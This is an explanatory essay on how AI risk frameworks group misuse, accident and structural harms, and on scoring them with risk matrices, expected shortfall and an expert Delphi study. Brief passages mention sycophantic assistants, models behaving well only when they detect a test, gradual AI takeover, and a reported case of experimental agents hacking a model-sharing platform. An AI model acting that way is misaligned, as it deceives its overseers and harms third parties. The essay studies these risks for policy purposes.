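# How putting structural, accidental and malicious AI harms in one framework changes priorities

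## Three causes of harm, and what a risk framework does with them

An AI risk framework is a document that lists ways AI could do harm and sets out, explicitly or implicitly, which to assess, in what order, and what to do about them. AI companies, legislatures, standards bodies and academics write these frameworks, many of which sort harms by cause. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm on purpose, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. Structural risk is the risk that AI changes incentives or conditions in ways that lead to harm, even if no one misuses it and no system fails.

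The remedies for these harms have little in common. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons can hinder terrorists, for example, while retraining can help people who lose their jobs to AI. Yet one document often has to cover both kinds of harm, and people disagree about how that affects priorities. Some worry that a broad framework leads to weak safeguards too general to work well for any particular risk, or that frequent everyday harms draw attention away from rare catastrophes. Others worry that if frameworks focus narrowly on catastrophe, nobody will be responsible for slow and scattered harms.

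### The last step in the causal chain

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI policy divided risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories were not enough, because both focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policies then target that step through ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

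From the misuse perspective, the person who should have acted differently is a malicious individual, whose motives or access policymakers might change. From the accident perspective, it is an engineer, who might have shown more patience, competence or caution. On both views, better behaviour by one agent would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that in many situations the risk stays about the same no matter which one person behaves better. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving. Someone who takes the structural perspective therefore looks for ways to change the behaviour of many actors together, usually through laws, shared norms or international agreements.

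They illustrate this with the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways helped cause the war and widen it. Mobilisation depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise fully or not at all, and states that mostly meant to defend themselves ended up fighting. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But if the account is even partly right, a technology that worked as designed and that nobody abused made a catastrophe more likely, and a framework that covers only misuse and accidents would leave out this kind of harm.

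Influence also runs in the other direction, from existing pressures to how people build and deploy AI. These pressures can contribute to harms that at first look like plain accidents, such as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, includes both directions and adds a third type, the feedback loop, as when distrust over autonomous weapons drives rivals to build more of them. Kilian also argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. That is plausible, but it makes "structural" less useful as a category for sorting risks, because nearly all of them would fit.

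### Overlap, and the word "accident"

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, or how much changing them would reduce it, but not what share of AI risk is structural or how much priority "structural risk" deserves. This is a difficulty for anyone writing a framework, who has to sort risks into categories and allocate resources to them. In a later reply beneath the post, its author went further, saying that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often from a mixture, and that sorting cases by which one "mostly" explains them tends to confuse.

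Krueger's objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) is more about blame ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Krueger argued that calling a catastrophe an accident excuses developers who knew or should have known what they were risking, while calling it misuse suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In Krueger's view, most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger attributed the large majority of existential risk from AI to structural causes, but Clarke and Whittlestone think proportions of this kind have no clear meaning.

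Many of the replies to Krueger disputed the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger granted some of this but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, when their incentives push them to take less. Steven Byrnes gave a harder case, in which two countries each use a powerful AI to win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire. The systems pursued the goal their designers gave them, and neither side need have been a bad actor, so Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy between accident and misuse fails there.

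Safety engineers avoid part of this dispute by distinguishing hazards, which are conditions in a system that can lead to harm, from accidents, which are harms that have happened, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains. Under these definitions, an accident can have both a structural cause and a culprit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the 737 MAX crashes, the *Challenger* shuttle disaster and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to common organisational mechanisms, and argues that AI developers face the same ones.

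Law draws finer distinctions, which a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed as five steps: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and finally accident. A current lawsuit shows how the choice of category can matter. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's experimental AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested the technology without adequate safeguards, which is closer to recklessness. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem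 faced by "every major AI lab", according to the summary at the top of The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That is a structural explanation that also serves as a defence, much as Shah's remark about the word would suggest.

### Where misalignment belongs

Misalignment roughly means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not want. Researchers first treated it as a kind of accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour, and included cases where developers specify the wrong objective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stays close to that usage by listing loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside fabricated facts and faulty code.

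*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, separates misalignment from mistakes and lists them alongside misuse and structural risks. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, while a mistaken one causes harm without knowing it. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to mean only that the reason for the bad output lies in the system or its training. An assistant that flatters users because human raters rewarded agreement is misaligned, while one that jokes with someone at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral, has made a mistake.

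The split is practical, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes but less well against a system that might behave itself whenever it detects a test. Shah and colleagues would therefore treat a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws a similar line, using the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft to a missing hyphen as its main example of an accident. Clarke and Whittlestone point to a third possible category for AI takeover risks. In some takeover scenarios, competent and well-meaning firms gradually hand over control because that is the only way to stay competitive. These scenarios don't require malice or incompetence, so "structural" seems the best label for them.

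Safeguards against different causes of harm can work against each other. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants is also a better tool for a malicious operator. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that alignment need not do so in principle. A framework that scores progress on only one cause could therefore record an improvement when overall risk has not fallen.

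### Cause is not severity

Nothing so far settles how bad a harm is. Malicious and structural causes can each produce small harms and enormous ones:

| | Small harm to each person | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious cause** | A scammer clones a relative's voice and gets a modest payment | An attacker uses AI to develop and release a biological weapon |
| **Structural cause** | Cheaper data collection wears away people's privacy | AI makes hidden nuclear forces easier to find, and a crisis turns into nuclear war |

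In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, deterrence depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helps rivals track submarines and mobile missiles, even a government that only wants to defend itself has reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the war that follows might not involve AI. Accidents also range in severity, from a chatbot that recommends glue on pizza to a system that deliberately disempowers people.

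Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. These include intent, the number of agents involved and whether the causal path is linear, but not severity. Chin classifies a biological attack as intentional, single-agent and linear, and links structural risks with non-linear paths, where small disturbances cascade. Catastrophe also doesn't require very advanced AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) looks for indirect routes to existential risk from narrow systems.

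Two further terms describe how harm is distributed. A diffuse harm is spread over many people, events or years, with no single incident that accounts for it. A tail risk is a low-probability outcome so severe that it can dominate the expected loss, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. Diffuse harms are not always structural. For example, thousands of small voice-clone frauds are diffuse but malicious, while nuclear war is structural but extremely concentrated.

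Some invented numbers show why the two are hard to rank together. Suppose one AI risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten million people, and another kills 4,000 people every year in scattered incidents. The first has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, two and a half times that of the second. But in almost every year, an incident log would show 4,000 deaths from the second and none from the first. If the true chance were instead 1 in 10,000, the first risk's expected toll would fall to 1,000 and the ranking would reverse. Even decades without a death from the first risk would do little to establish which probability was right.

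A framework can group harms with different causes and still separate them by severity. Shah and colleagues first limit their scope to harms serious enough to significantly harm humanity, then consider every cause that might produce them. Many other frameworks group harms that differ in both cause and severity. Bengio and colleagues, for example, put voice-clone scams and biological weapons in the same category, although they warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action.

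### Lists, weights and sequences

That warning makes sense only because a framework has more important jobs than listing the risks it covers. It also sets how much each risk counts, whether through a score, a legal threshold or just the space it gets, and what must happen first. The strictest form of this ordering is a release condition, a rule that blocks deployment or development until stated safeguards are in place.

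Shah and colleagues list four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but plan in detail only for the first two. They set mistakes aside mainly because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm. They set structural risks aside because each tends to need its own approach, often with new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They call structural risks "a much bigger category" and never judge them to be small. So a risk can get lower priority because of who is writing the framework, regardless of its size.

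Bengio and colleagues decline to rank risks, but they give some more space than others. Of the 51 pages in their chapter on risks, 26 cover malicious use, 13 cover malfunctions and 12 cover systemic risks, meaning risks from widespread deployment across society. (EU law uses "systemic" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.) Page counts are a crude measure of priority and may mostly reflect where the evidence is.

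### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that broader frameworks require weaker safeguards. General safeguards, such as audits and incident reporting, help somewhat against many risks, while specific ones, such as a filter for biological weapons requests, address one. If a framework requires only measures that apply to every listed risk or that every party accepts, it will keep the audits and lose the filter. The hypothesis would gain support if broad frameworks required only general safeguards where narrow ones imposed release conditions for the same risk. A broad framework with a strict release condition for one of its listed risks would count against it. A voluntary framework may be weak because it is voluntary rather than because it is broad, so the clearest evidence would come from a single company or legislature that widened its framework and either kept or dropped its specific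 safeguards.

One hypothesis is that rare catastrophes, or tail risks, get less attention once they are on the same list as frequent harms. Their making up a small share of the list is weak evidence for this, since one item in twenty can still block a release. Better evidence would be a tail risk that got a lower score, or less funding, testing or legislators' time, after more common harms were added to the list. If attention to both rose together, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

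**Neglect of diffuse harms.** This is the opposite worry, but it can be true alongside the second because it concerns narrow frameworks. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people preoccupied with misuse and misalignment may be making a mistake similar to that of the economist William Stanley Jevons, who expected Britain to run out of coal and so never considered what would happen if it kept burning it. A framework can exclude a harm without neglecting it if another institution covers that harm. For example, the 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report dropped bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel, which may take up those subjects. Supporting the hypothesis would require cases in which a harm fails a framework's entry test, the criteria a risk must meet before the framework covers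 it, and no other institution deals with it.

A lack of recorded damage would not by itself refute this last hypothesis, because a slow harm can look the same as no harm in its early years. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, described the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical and not yet realised. That may be right, but it also matters whether anyone is responsible for measuring such harm.

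## Scoring unlike harms on one severity scale

A framework that covers many kinds of harm needs a way to compare them. The usual method is to rate each harm's likelihood and severity, then combine the two ratings into a priority. Many organisations do this with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a label such as "low" or "high" in every cell. The matrix is quick to use and can handle harms that nobody knows how to count. But the top category on each axis usually has no upper limit, which matters a lot when some harms are very frequent and others are very large.

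### Likelihood times severity

When analysts have actual numbers, they can rank risks by expected loss. For outcomes with probabilities p and losses x, that is:

E[L] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A risk matrix replaces these numbers with categories. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. Matrices can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the results can be worse than random.

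Suppose, for example, that a risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each into low and high at 0.5, and that every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is high on one axis, so it is labelled a medium risk, although its likelihood times its severity is 0.09. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both axes, so it is labelled a low risk, although its product is 0.14. In this set, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low risk.

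It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that can pass through donated blood, where the severe ones are mostly the rarest. The matrix ordered the real infections acceptably and failed only when they added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Range compression was a problem even with the real data, because the "low" category held risks that differed a thousandfold. They advised using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

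Even the exact products need careful interpretation. In the same data, HIV scored 0.1, while the much milder Epstein-Barr virus, which 90% of donors carried, scored 90. Vatanpour and colleagues think the lack of high scores probably reflects the effort already made against the worst infections. If so, HIV's low score is partly due to safeguards and would be a poor reason to drop them.

Risk matrices can also underrate frequent harms. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the top frequency rating. The one-ounce leak is then rated a medium risk and the ten-pound leak a high risk, although the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

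The top level of the frequency scale covered both hourly and weekly leaks, so they counted the same. This can push a diffuse harm down a ranking, because much of its size comes from how often it recurs. An open-ended top level for severity can do the same to catastrophes. Which kind of harm is ranked too low depends on where the scales stop. The international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists another limitation that affects diffuse harm: users cannot add up low risks to make a medium one, however many there are.

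### Five levels for ten kinds of harm

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put misuse, accident and structural risks on a single scale. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

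The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from published frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this under both "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts.

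Each level had a description, or anchor, in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The anchors for money and physical harm were as follows:

| Level | Financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| **1 Negligible** | Under $10,000 | At most minor injuries |
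| **2 Minor** | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| **3 Substantial** | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| **4 Severe** | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million deaths |
| **5 Catastrophic** | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

A risk's mean severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

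S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

This average can give a lower score to a harm with a much larger expected loss. In a hypothetical example, harm A is certain to happen and is "substantial", so it costs at most $100 million. Harm B has a 90% chance of being negligible and a 10% chance of being catastrophic, with a loss of at least $100 billion. Harm A scores 3 and harm B scores only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or 1.4, but B's expected loss is at least $10 billion, at least 100 times A's.

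This happens because the money anchors rise by a factor of about 100 per level, while the level numbers rise by one. Averaging the levels is therefore much like averaging the number of zeros in the loss. B's score of 1.4 then corresponds to a loss of about $6,000. B would need a 50% chance of catastrophe to match A's score, but a 1 in 1,000 chance is enough to match A's expected loss. If B's catastrophe cost $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, its score would still be 1.4.

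Krisper's more general objection is that level numbers only rank severity. "Severe" is worse than "substantial", but the scale doesn't define by how much, so adding or multiplying the numbers has no defined meaning. Saeri and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking experts for the probability of each severity level, which lets readers ignore the average and look directly at the top level.

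### Measuring the tail

Banks had a similar problem with value-at-risk, long their standard measure of market risk. A bank chooses a share of worst cases, say the worst 20%, and value-at-risk is the smallest loss among them. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, objected that this measure takes no account of how serious the losses beyond that threshold are. They argued for expected shortfall, the average loss over all the worst cases. If α is the chosen share and q(u) is the size of loss that has probability u of being exceeded, then:

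ES(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

Half of the worst 20% of cases for harm B are catastrophic, and the other half involve negligible losses. Value-at-risk is the smallest loss in that group, under $10,000, which puts B far below A. Expected shortfall is the group's average loss, at least $50 billion, which is at least 500 times A's figure.

In reforms that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall to capture tail risk. Together with several other changes in the reforms, this would have raised the median bank's capital requirement for market risk by about 22%.

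Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought that no single number was enough to describe risk. Multiplying probability by consequence can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score, which they considered plainly wrong. They preferred to keep the whole curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each amount of damage. Where the damage is of different kinds, such as deaths and lost property, they would give each kind its own dimension. A framework that did this would not have to decide how many dollars equal a death, but it would not produce a ranking.

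### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| **Power centralisation** | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
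| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states, and "false information" covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. So the top five include misuse, accidents and structural risks. Weapons ranked in the top group even though the list also included everyday harms such as toxic content and fraud. This is weak evidence against the worry that broad lists obscure catastrophic risks, because nobody asked a similar panel to rate a shorter list.

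Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 in mean severity, but experts rated the chance of catastrophe about two-thirds higher for dangerous capabilities. The means are close because false information scores slightly higher when the catastrophic level is left out, averaging about 3.2 against about 3.1. Ranking by the mean would treat the two risks as equals and hide a difference that matters to anyone worried about catastrophe. The intervals overlap slightly and different groups of experts rated the two risks, so the difference in the chance of catastrophe is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

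Expected shortfall doesn't help much here, because it is calculated from losses and the survey collected only severity levels. The worst 10% of outcomes are all catastrophic for both risks, so both score 5. In the worst 20%, dangerous capabilities still score 5 and false information scores about 4.6. These scores don't show how far the damage might exceed $100 billion or a million deaths.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, plots each risk's expected severity against its likelihood of significant harm. Unlike severity in a standard risk matrix, expected severity already includes likelihood, so the two axes largely repeat each other. A very unlikely but very large risk will tend to sit low on both.

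Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding these up. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% or more. If the same few events accounted for most of them, that chance could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The categories do overlap, since an AI-assisted biological weapon could fall under either weapons or dangerous capabilities.

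With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities nearly halved, to 12%, though the falls in mean severity look modest. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for power centralisation. The last three are largely structural.

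Competitive dynamics fell furthest down the list, from 16.6% to 7%, and misalignment dropped by eight points to 9%. The survey does not show whether experts thought these risks were easier to reduce or whether the higher starting figures left more room to fall. It also did not define the mitigations in detail, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

The experts also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They thought users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among 14 economic sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most exposed. They held developers responsible for nearly all 24 risks, including several that Google DeepMind left to other institutions in its safety plan. But Saeri and colleagues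 themselves argue that safeguards inside a model cannot fix market structure or the distribution of gains, so it isn't clear what developers could do about some of the risks assigned to them.

### What the thresholds decide

The "18 of 24" result depends heavily on where the top level begins. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year and would have counted as catastrophes. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparison and say that small changes in the anchors could move risks across it.

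Some experts reached the top level by adding up ordinary losses. One, writing about false information, called scam losses "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The rubric has no such level, but the expert presumably meant $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another used the same annual figure for discrimination. It is reasonable to count a diffuse harm as catastrophic even without a single disaster, but a "catastrophe" in these results may then be either five years of fraud or a pandemic that kills millions, and a government would prepare for those in very different ways.

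The anchors may not be equivalent across areas. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale puts at level 5 beside one million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The implied exchange rate between money and human harm also varies by level. At the upper limit of "substantial", $100 million sits beside 99 casualties, or about $1 million per casualty. At the upper limit of "severe", $10 billion sits beside a million deaths, or $10,000 per death. Nobody chose these rates, but anyone who compares a financial risk with a physical one on this scale is using them.

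MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, instructed experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest severity level that applied. This makes the problem worse because a risk that is severe in one area gets the same score as one that is severe in all ten, and the area with the most lenient anchor can determine the score.

Category boundaries also affect which risks pass a threshold. Two independent risks, each with a 6% chance of catastrophe, both fall below a 10% threshold when listed separately. Merged into one category, they have a nearly 12% chance and pass it, though the risks themselves are unchanged. Acerbi and Tasche rejected value-at-risk mainly because it has the same defect, in that the figure for two combined risks can be larger than the sum of their separate figures. This never happens with expected shortfall. Saeri and colleagues' category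 of weapons and cyberattacks ranges from national weapons programmes to lone attackers with ordinary AI tools, and a finer list might well have put some of its parts below 10%.

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments involved different people and questions, so the comparison with the experts' estimates is loose, but it suggests that much of the probability the experts placed on the top level, "catastrophic", belongs to events far smaller than the worst ones it includes.

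One of the study's conclusions is hard to accept as it stands. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks, which would require mitigation. The paper makes a similar claim, citing American dam-safety guidelines. But it also describes its percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A tolerability limit for dams is useful because engineers can estimate how often dams fail. The experts here were specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, they rated only their own fields, and some had volunteered for the survey, all of which could have raised their estimates.

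### Harms that fit the scale badly

The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and deliberate disinformation and influence at 22.1%. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on AI systems, came 8th, compared with 20th on the severity scale.

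Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may stand out more, or that the experts may have cared about something the scale did not capture. The second explanation seems plausible for overreliance, since none of the ten areas covers emotional dependence or weakened social ties. An expert could consider these serious and have nowhere to record them. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that people can more easily imagine a security disaster reaching the thresholds than gradual social and economic change doing so. If so, ratings on this scale understate some diffuse harms even though the list includes them, which means that broad frameworks can also neglect diffuse harms, as narrow ones do.

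A clearer case is the welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks. The scale did not cover harm to an AI system, so experts were told to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and asked readers not to take the low scores to mean that the subject is unimportant.

Severity scores also depend on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the system. One expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The alternative is an expensive blood test that many of the same patients could not get. Depending on the baseline, the formula either causes dozens of deaths a year or prevents some. The scale did not specify a baseline, so experts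 had to choose their own.

### Whether to rank at all

The best argument for a common scale is that people have to choose anyway. Money, staff and legislators' time are limited, and someone who funds work on biological weapons before work on job losses has compared the two, even without a scale. A published scale at least makes the comparison visible. Readers can object to the kidney example, or to $10,000 per death, only because Saeri and colleagues wrote down their anchors and published the experts' reasons. Power centralisation also scored close to weapons on the common scale, which would be hard to see if each risk had its own scale.

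Others doubt that the probabilities at the top of such a scale mean anything. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that governments have to prioritise and that proof of an existential risk may come too late. But they regard numerical estimates of that risk as speculation presented as measurement. The Delphi results give them some support. The experts' average scores clustered around "substantial", and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Expected loss depends mostly on that probability, so the ranking does too.

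Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's suggestion that restricting AI would increase it. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argued that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still be useful to policymakers. Kaplan and Garrick had made a similar point about nuclear power four decades earlier. They held that probability expresses a state of knowledge, so a lack of data is a reason to use it.

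A rough probability is often enough to rank two harms. Harm B has a larger expected loss than harm A whenever B's chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000, so people who estimate that chance at 2% and at 20% should both rank B higher. But if credible estimates fell both above and below 1 in 1,000, the ranking could go either way, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like this.

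Even a correct ranking would not settle where to spend money. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and Cox warned that risk categories alone cannot guide spending. Suppose $1 million could either prevent half of harm A, saving up to $50 million, or cut B's chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, that reduction is worth $10 million, so the money would do more good against A, although B is the far larger risk. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the same reduction is worth $100 million and B should come first, even though B's score would still be 1.4.

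## Academic checklists and benchmarks that count every item equally

Academic lists of AI risks mostly avoid these arguments by giving no scores, but they still influence priorities. If a reviewer spends the same time on every item, a subject with six items gets six times as much attention as a subject with one, so whoever drew up the categories has set the weights, perhaps without meaning to.

### Counting entries

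The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest collection of risks from the research literature, and it supplied the 24 risks for the Delphi study. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,725 entries from 74 published frameworks and classifies them in two ways. A causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

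*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, uses a causal taxonomy that has no place for incentives. Its categories for intent roughly separate misuse from accidents, but a structural risk has to go under "human", "AI" or a residual category, "other", which took 21% of the entries. Coders followed each framework's own wording. If a framework blamed developers for biased output but said that "the model generates" it, the entry could count as caused by AI. Overall, coders attributed 42% of entries to AI and 38% to humans. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human-caused risks with training requirements and the AI-caused ones with technical standards, but that relies heavily on a split that partly reflects how the frameworks phrased their risks.

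The preprint, which covered 65 frameworks after an update in 2025, also gives two measures of how much attention each subdomain gets. Here are five of the 24:

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic content** | 8% | 33% |
| **Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm** | 5% | 57% |
| **Inequality and job quality** | 3% | 41% |
| **Multi-agent risks** | 3% | 5% |
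| **Competitive dynamics** | 1% | 21% |

Toxic content has more entries than weapons and cyberattacks, but far fewer frameworks mention it. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, have about as many entries as inequality and job quality, but only about three frameworks cover them, compared with about 27 for the latter. Specialists probably divide their own subject into more entries than other people would, which makes it look like a common concern when entries are counted.

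Neither column measures danger, and Slattery and colleagues say the database does not capture likelihood or severity. They also left out documents that cover only one kind of risk, so a report solely about biological weapons would not count toward either column.

The AI Risk Repository recommends its 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A company that gave each one equal time would spend 25% of its review on the six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains, and about 4% on the single subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Suppose someone split that subdomain into five, one for cyberattacks and one each for chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons. These would make up 5 of 28 items and get about 18% of the time, though the weapons would be no more dangerous than before. This somewhat supports the worry that long lists draw attention away from catastrophic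 risks, but only for users who divide their time equally.

### Where the list starts

The domain taxonomy grew out of a 2022 list of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The list had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. When Slattery and colleagues tried to fit other frameworks' risks into these areas, the ones that most often didn't fit were failures and limitations of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or failures of governance. They added a seventh domain for AI system safety, which includes misalignment and would have had no heading in a checklist based on the original six areas. In the preprint, this domain holds 26% of all entries, more than any other.

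For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues chose risks by scale. They searched academic databases for systemic risks as the EU defines them, narrowed 1,781 documents to 86, and found 13 categories of risk. They separately listed 50 sources of risk, including opaque models and unclear responsibility. Listing sources separately suits structural risk quite well, because a bad incentive can contribute to several harms without needing its own category.

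Every category in this taxonomy is large-scale by definition, but Uuk and colleagues do not rank the categories or judge how plausible they are. They list them alphabetically, reasoning that their importance may vary with context and over time. Loss of control therefore comes first, under "Control", and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons come last, under "Warfare". The categories also overlap. A disinformation campaign before an election could belong under democracy, information or fundamental rights, so a user who gave each category equal time might look at it three times.

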